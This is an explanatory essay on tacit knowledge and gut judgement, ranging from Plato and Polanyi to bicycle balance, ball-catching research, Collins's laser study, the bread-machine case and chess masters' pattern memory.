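# Tacit knowledge and gut instinct: whether intuitive judgement is a form of reasoning and can be made explicit

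## What tacit knowledge and gut judgement are, and three views of them

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that shows in what a person does or judges but that the person cannot fully state. For example, an experienced driver waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic lets one gap go and takes the next, but can usually explain the choice only by saying that the second gap looked long enough. The psychologist Gary Klein, who has studied decisions under time pressure since the 1980s, told Bruce Bower of *Science News* that knowing when to turn separates practised drivers from sixteen-year-olds. Explicit knowledge consists of the names, facts and rules that a person can put into words. A sixteen-year-old who has recently taken the written test may have as much explicit knowledge of driving as an experienced driver.

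A gut judgement, or intuitive judgement, is a judgement that comes to mind quickly and without awareness of the steps that led to it. The driver's "now" is an example. A person keeps tacit knowledge for years, whereas a gut judgement is an event, and it does not always draw on tacit knowledge. A gambler's conviction that red is due arrives as fast as the driver's judgement but is not based on knowledge. A cue is an observable feature on which a judgement may rest, such as a pause in someone's speech or a patch of pale skin. The driver's cues might be the distance of the next car and how fast it seems to grow, but the driver cannot say, so somebody else has to find out.

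Philosophers have tried to define tacit knowledge more strictly. *Tacit Knowing* (Malik, 2021) starts from Georg Hans Neuweg's definition, which requires the knowledge to show in behaviour, including perceiving and deciding as well as bodily movement. Malik uses this condition to question the example of the slave in Plato's *Meno*, who gets a geometry problem wrong until Socrates' questions lead him to the answer. Unlike the driver, the slave could not use whatever he had in him beforehand. Thomas Nagel added a further condition when he argued against Noam Chomsky's claim that children tacitly know universal principles of grammar. He held that it must be possible in principle to bring tacit knowledge to the knower's mind, so that the knower would recognise the rule. Chomsky's principles are too abstract for that, and Nagel cautiously suggested that learning a first language might be more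 like digestion.

People also use "gut" for two different things. Messinger, in *Two Guts*, distinguishes the snap gut, a split-second first impression, from the reflective gut, a sense of what to do that comes after long thought, much explicit reasoning and perhaps a night's sleep. Advice to trust one's gut can mean either, so people who disagree about the advice may have different meanings in mind. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, writing for Cambridge University Press, reports that he asked hundreds of executives how often their important professional decisions were in the end gut decisions, and that the average answer was half the time. These executives had already looked at the data, so the figure is their own estimate of how often they relied on the reflective gut in the end, not on first impressions.

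The definition of a gut judgement fits the snap kind exactly. It fits the reflective kind only in the final step, because the person weighs the considerations consciously but still reaches the verdict without deriving it. A judgement's speed is a poor guide to how much experience it draws on. A physician who immediately senses that something is wrong with a patient may be relying on twenty years of practice.

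People have long held three views of what a judgement like this is. On the appetite view, it is a liking or aversion mistaken for a judgement. On the magical view, it is a gift from outside the person, and there are no reasons for the person to find. On the hidden-reasoning view, it is reasoning that the person is not aware of. Plato stated both the appetite view and the magical view.

### The cook and the doctor

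In the *Gorgias*, a dialogue that Plato wrote in the fourth century BC, Polus asks Socrates what art rhetoric is, and Socrates answers that it is not an art. He calls it a knack for producing gratification, and says the same of cookery, which is a "habitude or knack" in W. R. M. Lamb's 1925 translation on Perseus, a digital library of ancient texts. Socrates argues that medicine and gymnastic look after the body, that justice and legislation look after the soul, and that each has a counterfeit that aims at pleasure. Cookery is the counterfeit of medicine, self-adornment of gymnastic, rhetoric of justice, and sophistry of legislation. He says a doctor would starve if he had to compete with a cook before a jury of boys over which of them understands food.

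Socrates combines two complaints here. The knack aims at what is pleasant and ignores what is best, and its practitioners have "no account to give" of the things they apply, so they cannot name the cause of anything they do. Later in the *Gorgias*, he develops the second complaint by arguing that medicine is based on study of the patient's nature and the cause of its own procedures, while cookery involves no study even of pleasure, its whole business.

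Either complaint can apply without the other. A food chemist may know exactly why sugar pleases people and still aim only to please them. A nurse who senses that a baby is falling ill may be aiming at the baby's health, and be right, without being able to explain the judgement.

The nearest thing to a theory of gut judgement in the dialogue is an aside. Socrates says that if the soul did not supervise the body, and the body judged foods by the gratification they gave, the medicinal, the healthy and the tasty would be indistinguishable. On this view, a judge who does not reason has only pleasure and discomfort to go by, and these track the wrong qualities. But whether they do is a question of fact, and the answer varies. Disgust at rotten meat, for example, is a feeling and a fairly good guide to what not to eat.

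### Poets and statesmen

In the Perseus text of the dialogue *Ion*, Ion, a rhapsode or professional reciter of Homer, admits that he has plenty to say about Homer but dozes off when anyone brings up another poet. Socrates finds this odd, because anyone who can tell who talks sense about diet can also tell who talks nonsense, and nobody has met a critic who could judge only the paintings of Polygnotus. He argues that an art covers its whole subject, so Ion's skill, which covers only Homer, is not an art. He concludes that a divine power moves Ion, much as a magnet pulls an iron ring which then pulls another. The Muse moves the poet, who moves the rhapsode, who moves the crowd.

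In the next passage of the dialogue (text on Perseus), Socrates says that a poet is "a light and winged and sacred thing" and can compose only when out of his senses. As proof, he cites Tynnichus of Chalcis, whose only poem worth mentioning was a hymn that everybody sang.

Socrates concludes more than his argument supports. We would expect a man who has given his attention only to Homer to have a narrow skill, so there is no need to explain it by a god. Ion himself doubts that he is mad when he praises Homer, and a detail he mentions supports him. He watches the audience closely from the platform because he will make money if they cry and lose it if they laugh, so he seems to be reading their reactions as he performs.

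In Plato's *Meno* (translated by Lamb, 1924), Socrates gives the same diagnosis of politicians. He first grants that people can be right without knowing why. A man who has never walked the road to Larisa but has a correct opinion about it will guide others there as well as a man who knows the way. But knowledge is more lasting, because "causal reasoning" ties it down. Without that, true opinions are like the statues of Daedalus, which in legend walked off unless someone tied them down. Socrates argues that Themistocles and the other great statesmen of Athens had only true opinion, since they could not make others like themselves. He compares them to soothsayers, who say many true things without understanding them, and concludes that virtue comes by "divine dispensation", though he allows for the exception of a statesman who could make someone else a statesman. The conclusion is hard to read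 as pure praise.

Benjamin Jowett's introduction to the *Ion*, published by Standard Ebooks, connects these statesmen with the poets in Plato's *Apology*, whose poems the bystanders could explain better than the poets could. If that is right, an explanation of the poems existed, but the poets did not have it.

### Hidden reasoning

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz separated perception from awareness, which allowed for reasoning that people don't notice. His *Principles of Nature and Grace Based on Reason* (1714, translated by Jonathan Bennett in 2004) gives the example of someone walking by the sea, who hears the roar, and so hears the little waves that make it up, without picking out any one of them. Leibniz thought music works in the same way. Its beauty lies in numerical relations, in how the vibrations of the sounding body coincide at certain intervals, and although the listener is unaware of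 how many there are, "the soul counts them all the same". He had already called music a hidden exercise of arithmetic by a mind that does not know it is counting, in a letter to the mathematician Christian Goldbach that Fortes (2021), in *Leibniz e a Música*, dates to 17 April 1712. Plato had set pleasure against reasoning, but Leibniz held that the pleasures of the senses are intellectual pleasures that people know only in a confused way.

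But he offered no evidence that anything does the counting, and elsewhere in the same work he defined reason much more narrowly. He thought that a dog that shrinks from a stick that once hurt it is acting from memory, and that people act the same way in three quarters of what they do. For example, they expect daylight tomorrow because it has always come. Only the astronomer, who knows the cause, expects it by reason. By that standard, much practical experience does not count as reasoning.

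The German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz was willing to call this kind of memory a form of inference. He argued that sensations are signs of things, not pictures of them, so people have to learn what they signify. *The Facts of Perception* (1878) explains that repeated perceptions leave traces in memory, the regular ones grow stronger while the accidental ones fade, and what remains works as a general rule. This rule is the major premise of a syllogism, though nobody ever put it into words and the experiences behind it have "long since disappeared from memory". A fresh impression supplies the minor premise, and the person is aware only of the conclusion, as an expectation. Helmholtz mentions a berry that turns red and sweet as it ripens, which can illustrate the form: red berries of this kind have been sweet, this one is red, so this one will be sweet.

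His main comparison is with a native language. A child learns what words mean only from examples of their use. As an adult, the same person immediately follows subtle shifts in meaning, but doesn't know when or from which examples they learned the words, and would struggle to define them.

Helmholtz had earlier called these connections of ideas "unconscious inferences". By 1878 he avoided the phrase, because Schopenhauer and his followers used it for an idea he thought obscure and unjustified. He kept the theory, but acknowledged that such processes lack the critical certainty of scientific inference. Gigerenzer (2012), in *Unconscious Inferences*, describes them as "smart bets" and notes that they are hard to correct, since an optical illusion persists even when the viewer knows it is one. Philosophers still dispute whether processes that resist correction in this way count as inference.

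In the same address, Helmholtz explained consonance and dissonance entirely by beats and the auditory nerves' response to them, with no role for counting. Beats are the throbbing that two tones of nearly equal pitch produce as they drift in and out of phase. If he was right, the way the ear works explains Leibniz's best example. A person's responses may follow a numerical pattern without the person, or the person's soul, doing any arithmetic. The berry and the native language make a better case for hidden reasoning, because in those examples the response depends on what the person has learned.

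### Why it feels like magic, and what the feeling hides

The magical view fits a common experience, which Klein (2011), in *Insight*, explains without magic. Intuitive judgements draw on tacit knowledge, and people cannot trace where such a judgement came from as they often can with a fact. It seems to come from nowhere and feels like extrasensory perception, but Klein says it comes from the experience the person has built up. Gigerenzer similarly describes intuition as unconscious intelligence that grows out of years of experience. Experience is now the expert's main credential, but Plato held it against the cook. The Greek word he used, *empeiria*, which Lamb translates as "habitude", also means experience.

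Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who introduces Klein's talk, calls him "somewhat biased in favor of raw intuition", and the explanation is indeed incomplete. Experience can account for a person's confident sense of how things are whether or not that sense is correct.

A similar problem arises in statistics. The usual correlation coefficient measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Suppose an analyst applies it to a vitamin that does good up to a certain dose and harm beyond it. The coefficient may come out near zero, and an unwary analyst will conclude that the vitamin does nothing. The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption of a straight line is false, and nothing in the calculation shows this.

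Intuitions rest on assumptions too. People generally come close when they guess the relative numbers of restaurants in different fast-food chains, presumably because they see a rough sample as they go about town. They do worse at guessing what people die of, and overrate the causes that fill the newspapers, as if the news were a fair sample of deaths. Both guesses feel the same to the person making them. An analyst can at least look up what the coefficient assumes, but someone with an intuition has only a feeling of certainty, with no parts to check. The intuition can therefore seem more solid than an argument whose weak points are visible.

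People can test intuitions they cannot inspect by writing hunches down and later counting how many came true. They can then trust each kind of hunch as far as its record justifies, rather than ignoring them all. This requires feedback, which only some jobs provide.

### Three tests of explicitness

A good track record shows that a judgement is worth having, but it doesn't show what the judgement is based on or whether anyone could write that down. "Can it be made explicit?" combines several questions, and their answers may differ for the same skill.

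One test of an intuitive judgement is whether the person making it can state its grounds. Socrates demanded this of the cook. A fluent answer is not conclusive, because people can give sensible reasons that played no part in their judgement.

Another question is whether an outsider can write a rule that predicts the judgements. Malik borrows a distinction from Neuweg. Knowledge is tacit in the weak sense when the knower cannot put it into propositions but an observer can, and tacit in the strong sense when nobody ever can. Michael Polanyi, the philosopher whose work made tacit knowledge a topic in its own right, held the strong view. Failure to find a rule is weak evidence for his view, since another analyst may find one. Even a rule that matches a judge's verdicts may rely on different cues from the ones the judge used.

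The last test is whether the written rule lets a novice judge as well as the expert does. Themistocles failed an early version of it. The test is harder than it looks because an accurate rule may still not help a beginner. For example, a formula in metres and seconds might predict exactly which gaps in traffic an experienced driver will take, but it wouldn't help a sixteen-year-old at the junction who has no way to measure distance or time.

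## Riding a bicycle and building a laser: is there knowledge that cannot be written down?

Michael Polanyi, who held that some knowledge can never be put into words, was a leading physical chemist before he became a philosopher. Scientists have no rule for finding a promising problem and no firm rule for deciding when a result is established, but some of them do both much better than others. Polanyi's experience in the laboratory led him to ask what these scientists have, if it isn't a method. He looked for the answer in ordinary perception, which he thought worked in the same way as this ability.

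### From the clues to the whole

Someone first using a stick to feel the way in the dark notices only the handle jerking against the palm. With practice the jerks seem to disappear, and the person feels the tip of the stick touching a wall or a step. The person still depends on the jerks but now attends to the wall. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing: Its Bearing on Some Problems of Philosophy*, calls the awareness of the wall focal and the awareness of the jerks subsidiary. He defines tacit knowing as the act of putting subsidiary clues together into a whole, in which a person relies on the clues while attending to the whole.

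Polanyi thought this explained why people cannot say how they do things. They can describe what they attend to, but are unsure or ignorant about what they merely rely on. A swimmer may not know how he keeps afloat, or may be wrong about it, and still swim well. Attending to these clues does not help, because they then stop working as clues. A pianist who concentrates on her fingers may be unable to go on playing. Anyone who repeats the word "table" twenty times while attending to the lips and tongue will find that it stops meaning anything. Polanyi summed this up as "we can know more than we can tell". Economists later used the term "Polanyi's paradox" for the difficulty of automating skills that nobody can spell out.

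He also had some laboratory evidence. The psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock when those syllables appeared, but could not identify them when questioned. In an experiment by Hefferline and his collaborators, people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel. The researchers could detect the twitch only by amplifying the muscle's electrical current a million times.

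These experiments show that people can learn something without being able to state it, but not that nobody can state it. Lazarus and McCleary knew which syllables came before a shock, because they had chosen them. The pianist's trouble is also weak evidence for knowledge that nobody can state. She can't play well while watching her fingers, but someone else can film them, and she can study the film before she next practises. Polanyi granted that such motion studies are useful in training, but replied that they are always incomplete, since a learner who has mastered the fragments of a skill must still find the knack of coordinating them.

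Polanyi's better argument is that every explicit statement needs someone to understand and apply it, and that this understanding is tacit. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) imagines a person who has never seen a car and learns a driving manual by heart. To use the manual, this person has to match the illustrations to the parts, sit at the wheel and try things out, until the instructions have become part of the skill and the driver no longer focuses on the text. Polanyi concluded that all knowledge is "either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge".

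If the argument is right, nobody can write down everything a reader needs in order to use a text, because the reader must also interpret whatever the writer adds. But it may still be possible to write down any particular piece of knowledge. A driving manual may leave out how far to press the clutch, and the next edition may include it while relying on the reader to know something else.

Polanyi also disagreed with Helmholtz's theory of unconscious inference. He used the example of a skewed room, built by the psychologist Adelbert Ames, that looks rectangular from one viewpoint. A boy standing in the near corner looks taller than a man in the far corner. On Helmholtz's account, the viewer reasons unconsciously from the premise that rooms are rectangular. Polanyi pointed out that the viewer could equally start from the premise that boys are shorter than men and conclude that the room is crooked.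 Helmholtz's account is consistent with what the viewer sees, but it does not explain why he sees a rectangular room rather than a crooked one. Polanyi attributed this to the combined effect of the thousands of normal rooms the viewer has seen, most of which he can no longer recall.

That is close to Helmholtz's view, which had also appealed to the traces of forgotten experiences. Polanyi still called perception "a logical process of inference even though it is not explicit". So he too held a version of the hidden-reasoning view, but he denied that anyone could replace the reasoning with a set of rules.

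### A formula for balance

Polanyi's best-known example, riding a bicycle, involves a rule that physicists have written out. When the bicycle begins to lean, the rider steers towards that side, and the bicycle follows a curve. Polanyi gives the radius *r* of that curve as proportional to *v*²/α, where *v* is the speed and α is the angle of lean. For a given lean, the curvature of the path (1/*r*) must therefore be inversely proportional to the square of the speed.

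Wertheim (2007), in *Bicycle stability in no-hands riding*, gives the full equation, *R* = *v*²/(*g* sin *A*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared, and *A* is the angle of lean. A cyclist who rides at 4 metres per second and leans by 0.1 radian, just under 6 degrees, must follow a curve with a radius of about 16 metres. For the same lean, the radius is about 65 metres at twice the speed and about 4 metres at half the speed, which is why riders have to swing the handlebars so much at walking pace.

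A beginner who has memorised this equation and feels herself tipping to the left would have to measure her lean and speed, work out the radius of the curve and convert it into a handlebar angle. If her wheels touch the ground a metre apart, a curve with a 16-metre radius means turning the front wheel by about three and a half degrees. She has no instruments, and with her weight a metre above the ground, an uncorrected lean will double in under half a second. Even the right answer would leave her leaning, because the equation gives the curve that stops the lean from growing. To come upright, she has to steer more tightly than that, as Wertheim notes, and then straighten out. Polanyi called such knowledge "ineffectual, unless known tacitly".

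Practised riders probably don't know the equation tacitly either. Recordings of blindfolded riders, on a bicycle built without the features that normally help it steer itself, suggest that they mostly turned the handlebars according to how fast the bicycle was tipping, after a short delay, and added brief pushes to control the lean. This method is cruder than the equation and doesn't require squaring the speed. Malik offers a physicist who works out the rules of cycling as an example of making someone else's tacit knowledge explicit, but the physicist may have described the bicycle's path and missed what the rider responds to. Physicists have also disagreed about what keeps a bicycle stable. Physics Today's *The stability of the bicycle* describes a theory that the front wheel steers into the fall because it acts as a gyroscope, and notes that some doubted this because they thought the wheel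 was too light to steady a heavily loaded bicycle.

Perhaps the equation is too complicated to be a fair test. ACM Ubiquity's *Why We Don't Know Know-How* retells a demonstration that uses a much simpler rule. Welder friends gave Destin Sandlin, an expert rider, a bicycle with a gear that turned the front wheel the opposite way from the handlebars. He knew the correct rule, which fit in one sentence and required no measurement, but he needed eight months of daily practice to train his body to follow it before he could ride the bicycle. He then could not ride a normal bicycle, and took about fifteen minutes to recover the skill. This is one man's experience, not a controlled experiment, though nobody else could ride the machine at first either.

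### How people catch a ball

In ball-catching, researchers have identified the cue that people use, and have also checked whether they can report it. Consider a ball that comes straight towards a fielder who is standing where it will arrive at eye level. Leave out air resistance, and let the ball start at eye level too, with a horizontal speed *u* and a flight time *T*. At time *t* its height above the eye is ½*gt*(*T* − *t*), and its distance from the fielder along the ground is *u*(*T* − *t*). The tangent of the angle at which the fielder looks up is the height divided by the distance. The factor (*T* − *t*) cancels, which leaves:

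tan α = *gt*/2*u*

The tangent therefore grows at a steady rate until the catch, even while the ball is coming down. The angle also keeps rising, but more and more slowly. If *u* is 10 metres per second, the fielder is looking up at 26 degrees after one second, 44 after two and 56 after three. The fielder's gaze will rise and then fall if the ball will drop short, and will rise faster and faster towards the end if the ball will pass overhead.

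A fielder who uses this pattern does not need to know where the ball will land. Running forward, he speeds up if his gaze starts to drop and slows down if its rise begins to accelerate, so that he and the ball arrive together. *Implicit knowledge and motor skill* (Reed, McLeod and Dienes, 2010) cites several studies in which people ran this way. The popular version of the rule, to keep the angle of gaze constant, is a simplification. *Embodied Heuristics* (Gigerenzer, 2021) limits it to a ball already high in the air. Otherwise, Gigerenzer says, the player should keep the image of the ball rising at a constant rate, which corresponds to the steady growth of the tangent.

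Reed and colleagues first asked eighteen people, all of whom thought themselves above average at ball games, how they would know whether to move forwards or backwards for a catch. Only one mentioned the angle of gaze. He was a physics graduate student who worked it out on the spot, and he was wrong about how catchers use it. Some of the others said they went by experience. The rest said they went by the highest point of the ball's flight, and would stay put if that point was halfway between them and the thrower. They cannot be doing this, because a catcher's gaze rises smoothly as the ball passes its highest point and nothing in the view marks the moment. Fielders also start running before the ball reaches that point.

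The researchers then explained the angle of gaze to twenty-four students and asked how it would change for balls on five different paths. The students' accuracy reached 98% on some paths but was only 28% for a ball caught in front of the eyes, though they were just as confident in those answers. Skilled players did no better than people who rarely played.

In a third experiment, nine students caught balls while thinking about their gaze, and after each throw picked one of seven descriptions of how it had moved. Film of the catch each student made nearest to eye level showed that the angle of their gaze had risen throughout. One student chose the correct description. Six said their gaze had gone up and then stayed constant, and two said it had gone up and then dropped dramatically at the last moment.

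The groups were small, and "up and then constant" is nearly correct for an angle that rises more and more slowly. Reed and colleagues reply that catchers in earlier work had controlled the change at steeper angles than these, so they must be able to detect it. The two students' reports of a drop are harder to dismiss. Both students had been told to attend to their gaze and had just made the catch, yet they described a movement that had not happened.

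So an outsider can state the rule that catchers use but cannot state themselves. Whether a novice can use the written rule depends on the task. Gigerenzer says that beginners at sailing learn a version of it, which is that if another boat stays at the same angle from you, you are on a collision course and should turn. He also retells a Royal Air Force story from a historical analysis by Hamlin. Around the start of the Second World War, controllers who used radar to direct fighters towards enemy aircraft fell short of their target of a 90% interception rate, even with special calculating devices. An impatient commander showed that he could reach it by eye. Sir Henry Tizard, who chaired a committee on air defence, worked out a fixed-angle method from what the commander did, and the controllers learned it as the "Tizzy Angle".

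If the story is accurate, Tizard turned one man's gut judgement into a rule that let others do equally well. The controllers had an angle they could measure and time to apply the rule, while a beginner on a bicycle has neither.

### Ryle's regress

The catchers follow a rule without consulting it. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that most intelligent action must be like this. He was attacking the idea that to act intelligently is to do two things, first consider a rule and then carry it out. His argument runs as follows:

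1. Suppose that an action is intelligent only if the person has first consulted a rule for it, and has done so intelligently.
2. Consulting a rule is itself an action, and people can do it well or badly. They may pick a rule that doesn't fit the case, or misapply one that does.
3. So to consult the first rule intelligently, the person must already have consulted a second rule about how to consult the first.
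4. The same goes for the second rule, and for every rule after it.
5. The person would therefore never get as far as acting. But people do act intelligently, so the supposition is false.

Ryle's example was a witty person who can make good jokes and recognise bad ones but cannot explain how to do either. Ray applies the argument to a speaker who wants to plan witty remarks. The speaker would need another plan for making that plan.

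Ryle's regress argument proves only that people can act well without first consulting a rule. Their actions may still fit a rule that someone could discover, such as the gaze rule, which people follow without being aware of it.

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson went further in *Knowing How* (2001), arguing that knowing how to do something is knowing a fact. On their account, a woman knows how to ride a bicycle if there is some way of riding that she knows is a way for her to ride. They escape the regress by denying that people must consult a fact to use it. In an example they take from the philosopher Carl Ginet, someone leaving a room turns the knob and pushes the door, using the knowledge that this will open it without putting that knowledge into words or thinking about it.

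The obvious objection is that knowing the fact does not seem to be enough. If someone points to a passing cyclist and truthfully tells a non-rider, "That is a way for you to ride a bicycle," she knows the fact but still cannot ride. Stanley and Williamson reply that people can know the same fact under different "modes of presentation". Suppose a man sees someone in a mirror whose trousers are on fire, and doesn't realise it is himself. He knows that *that man's* trousers are on fire, but he won't reach for water until he knows it under the first-person mode, as the fact that *my* trousers are on fire. Similarly, the non-rider knows the way of riding only as something she can point to, while the cyclist knows it under a practical mode of presentation, which brings certain dispositions to act.

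This makes the knowledge statable only in a thin sense. A cyclist riding past can truthfully say "This is how I do it", but a non-rider learns nothing useful from the sentence, because she lacks the practical mode and no sentence supplies it. Critics have complained that "practical mode" is merely a new name for ability. Stanley and Williamson have some ground for distinguishing the two, since a pianist who loses both arms still seems to know how to play. But even if they are right that knowing how is knowing a fact, the non-rider still needs to practise.

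### Building a laser from the literature

It is not surprising that a text cannot replace a cyclist's knowledge, which has to control muscles from moment to moment. But physicists write papers so that others can repeat their work. In the early 1970s the British sociologist Harry Collins studied a case where this failed. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced a new kind of carbon dioxide laser in 1970. Physicists called it the TEA laser, for "transversely excited atmospheric pressure", because it works with gas at ordinary pressure and the electric discharge runs across the gas instead of along the tube. Laboratories in Britain began building their own, and Collins interviewed the scientists. The case suited his study because a laser either produces a beam or does not, so nobody could argue about who had succeeded.

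Collins reported in *The TEA Set* (1974) that no one had built a working laser from written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had been in personal contact with someone who had already built one. An informant who knew the literature but had never made a laser work was no use. Even contact with a successful builder did not guarantee success, which often took repeated visits and telephone calls.

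Written accounts left out details such as the length of the leads that carry current from the capacitors to the electrodes. These leads have to be short, or the discharge will be too slow. A circuit diagram shows that two parts connect but not how far apart they are. Scientists who had seen a working laser tended to copy its layout, so their leads were short even though nobody realised that the length mattered. Those who worked from a diagram put the parts wherever was convenient.

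Collins studied only a few laboratories, and they were not randomly assigned to learn by visiting or by reading. Those with good contacts may also have had more skill or money. Some of the scientists were secretive and answered only the questions visitors asked, so part of what visitors learned in person was ordinary information that someone had chosen not to publish.

The wire also counts against reading the study as evidence that some knowledge can never be written down. Once somebody knows that the wire's length matters, they can write it down in one line. The British failures show that authors leave out things they don't know they know.

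### Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

Collins came to much the same conclusion, and in 2010 he divided tacit knowledge into three kinds according to what keeps people from making it explicit. He called the first kind relational because it depends on the relations between people. Someone may keep a secret, wrongly assume that the reader already knows something, or, as with the wire, not realise that there is anything to tell. Collins thought that people could write down any piece of relational knowledge, but never all of it at once, because a writer cannot foresee what every reader will lack.

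Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain, and the standard example is balancing on a bicycle. Collins held that scientists can in principle describe this knowledge completely, even if riders cannot use the description. He imagined cycling where gravity is so weak that a bicycle takes a long time to topple. A rider there could look up the formula for balancing, work out the answer and steer accordingly, so riders on Earth can't do this because they think too slowly. Polanyi would have answered, correctly, that the rider still has to understand the formula. But a cook also has to understand a recipe for boiled eggs, and we don't conclude from this that boiling an egg can't be put into words.

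Collins thought collective tacit knowledge was the only kind that people could not write down. It belongs to a society, and individuals pick it up by living in that society. Keeping a bicycle upright takes somatic knowledge, but riding it through traffic is partly collective. The cyclist has to know how much room to claim, what a driver's glance means and when it is acceptable to bend the rules. These conventions differ between cities and change over time. A description of today's conventions would not settle what to do in a situation nobody has met before, but someone who grew up with them can usually tell.

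This is the weakest part of Collins's scheme. People who write rules cannot foresee every case, so readers will sometimes have to use judgement. But this repeats Polanyi's point about applying a manual, which holds for rules about lasers as well as manners. Guidebooks for newcomers are incomplete but still useful. Collins had a good argument that nobody will ever finish writing down the conventions of traffic, but a weaker one that there is some particular convention nobody could describe.

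### The baker and the bread machine

In the 1980s, engineers at the Japanese company Matsushita were developing a home bread-making machine, but their first prototype made poor bread. A master baker could not tell them what was wrong. Ikuko Tanaka, a member of the team, apprenticed herself to him and noticed that he twisted the dough as well as stretching it. The engineers then added ribs inside the machine to reproduce this movement, and the machine made good bread.

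The management scholars Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi made this a leading example in *The Knowledge-Creating Company* (1995), which argues that companies create knowledge partly by converting tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge. Nonaka had earlier called this "finding a way to express the inexpressible". Ray objects that the idea of conversion reverses Polanyi's point, which was that explicit knowledge always depends on a tacit part that nobody can convert.

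Gourlay, in *Conceptualizing knowledge creation*, doubts the story itself. Nonaka and Takeuchi sometimes describe the problem as the bread's taste and sometimes as the kneading. Gourlay says that taste depends on the ingredients, the maturing of the dough and the baking, but not on kneading. He may be dismissing kneading too quickly, because people who call a loaf tasty are often praising its texture, which kneading affects. But he is right that the engineers changed many things over a long development, and that people are often wrong about which change brought success.

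His larger objection is that the engineers had replaced the baker's task with a different one. People likewise had to set themselves a new problem, rather than copy birds, before they learned to fly. Gourlay uses a distinction that Collins had drawn with the philosopher Martin Kusch. Some tasks are "mimeomorphic": there is only one way to carry them out, so a machine can copy the movements. Others are "polimorphic", and people nearly always have to vary how they do them. Baking involves both. In 1940s Britain, machines were kneading large batches of dough, though much of the rest of the trade was still a craft. Designers often succeed by rearranging a job so that more of it is mimeomorphic.

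Collins and Ribeiro (2007), in *The bread-making machine*, tested the claim by making bread with and without a breadmaker and comparing what people did in each case. They found that the machine copies only the mechanical side of a few of the baker's actions, and that the rest of its success depends on people. For example, somebody has to buy the right flour, measure it, and decide whether the loaf is good enough to eat. They call the machine a "social prosthesis" because people make up for what it cannot do, just as the rest of the body does for an artificial limb.

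They are right about the baker's skill as a whole, but Nonaka and Takeuchi are right about the twist. The baker used it but could not tell the engineers about it. Tanaka saw it, described it and helped to build it into a machine, so in that limited sense a piece of tacit knowledge did become explicit. The difference between the twist and the whole skill would show if the flour were damp. A baker would feel that the dough was too slack and add flour. A simple bread machine would carry on with its programme, and an owner who knew nothing about dough would not notice until the loaf came out.

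## Chess masters and fire commanders: how practice turns analysis into recognition

A chess master often sees a good move at a glance where a club player thinks for ten minutes and picks a worse one. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot first published his study of chess players' thinking in 1946. According to Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, his masters considered about as many moves as weaker players did, or perhaps fewer, and searched to about the same depth. But they considered good moves, while the weaker players spent much of their time working out the consequences of bad ones. In a memory test, de Groot found a clue to why the masters had better moves in mind before they began to calculate.

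### Five seconds at the board

De Groot showed players a position from a grandmaster game for about five seconds, then asked them to reconstruct it from memory. Masters and grandmasters typically put 23 or 24 of 25 pieces on the right squares, while players below master level scored much lower. When the pieces were placed at random, the masters did no better than anyone else, so a better general memory could not explain their scores on the real positions.

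William Chase and Herbert Simon repeated the test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. In middle-game positions with about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly after one look, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were arranged at random, all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. The master complained that some of the real positions looked "unreasonable", and that he couldn't make sense of a position in the middle of an exchange. On nine calmer positions from a book of puzzles, he placed 81% of the pieces correctly, the amateur 49% and the beginner 33%. He recognised four of the nine positions but remembered them hardly any better than the other five (83% against 79%), so he was not just recalling games he knew.

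To find out what he was recalling, Chase and Simon filmed the players and timed the gaps between pieces. The players placed the pieces in bursts, with pauses of two seconds or more between them. Pieces within a burst tended to defend each other, stand next to each other or share a colour. Pieces on either side of a pause were related about as often as chance would predict. Chase and Simon called each burst a chunk. More than three quarters of the master's chunks were of three familiar kinds: chains of pawns, the usual defences around a castled king, and clusters of pieces of one colour.

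They proposed that everyone can hold only a few items, or chunks, in short-term memory, but a master's chunks are bigger. In the same way, a reader can repeat "the cat sat on the mat" after one look, but not the same seventeen letters in a jumble. The theory did not fit the results perfectly. The master's chunks were larger, as expected, but he also recalled more of them, nearly eight per middle-game position against about five for the beginner.

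Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, cite Chase and Simon's estimate that a chess master can immediately recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which take about a decade of serious play to learn. Nobody has counted these patterns, and the figure is an estimate of how many a player would need to perform as masters do.

Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, reviewed the experiments with random boards and found that strong players generally keep an advantage, though a much smaller one than on real positions. Chase and Simon tested only three players, so they could easily have missed it. The advantage fits their theory, because someone who knows tens of thousands of patterns should find a few of them on a random board by chance.

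If masters hold the chunks in short-term memory, a distracting task should drive them out, but *Five Seconds or Sixty?* cites experiments in which such tasks did little harm to masters' recall. Masters in *Expert Chess Memory*, a repeat of the 1973 study, also used much larger chunks than Chase and Simon's master had. Gobet and Simon therefore added templates to the theory. Jones and Chassy, in *The central role of memory in expert management intuition*, describe a template as a fixed core, such as the typical position after a certain opening, with slots for whatever varies from game to game. A master who recognises the core only has to fill in the slots.

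### From recognising a position to finding a move

To explain how remembering positions helps a player choose moves, Simon proposed that each familiar pattern is linked in memory to the moves that usually work in it, so a player who recognises the pattern also thinks of the moves. He defined intuition as the recognition of patterns stored in memory. Hodgkinson, Sadler-Smith and colleagues (2009) report in *Intuition in Organizations* that in 1987 he described intuitions as "analyses frozen into habit".

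Farnam Street's *Herbert Simon* reprints a 1986 passage in which Simon gave some evidence for the link. Grandmasters usually have an idea of the best move within five seconds, and four times out of five it is the move they finally prefer. When they must play too fast to do much more than react to the first cues they notice, they may drop below grandmaster level but almost always still play like masters.

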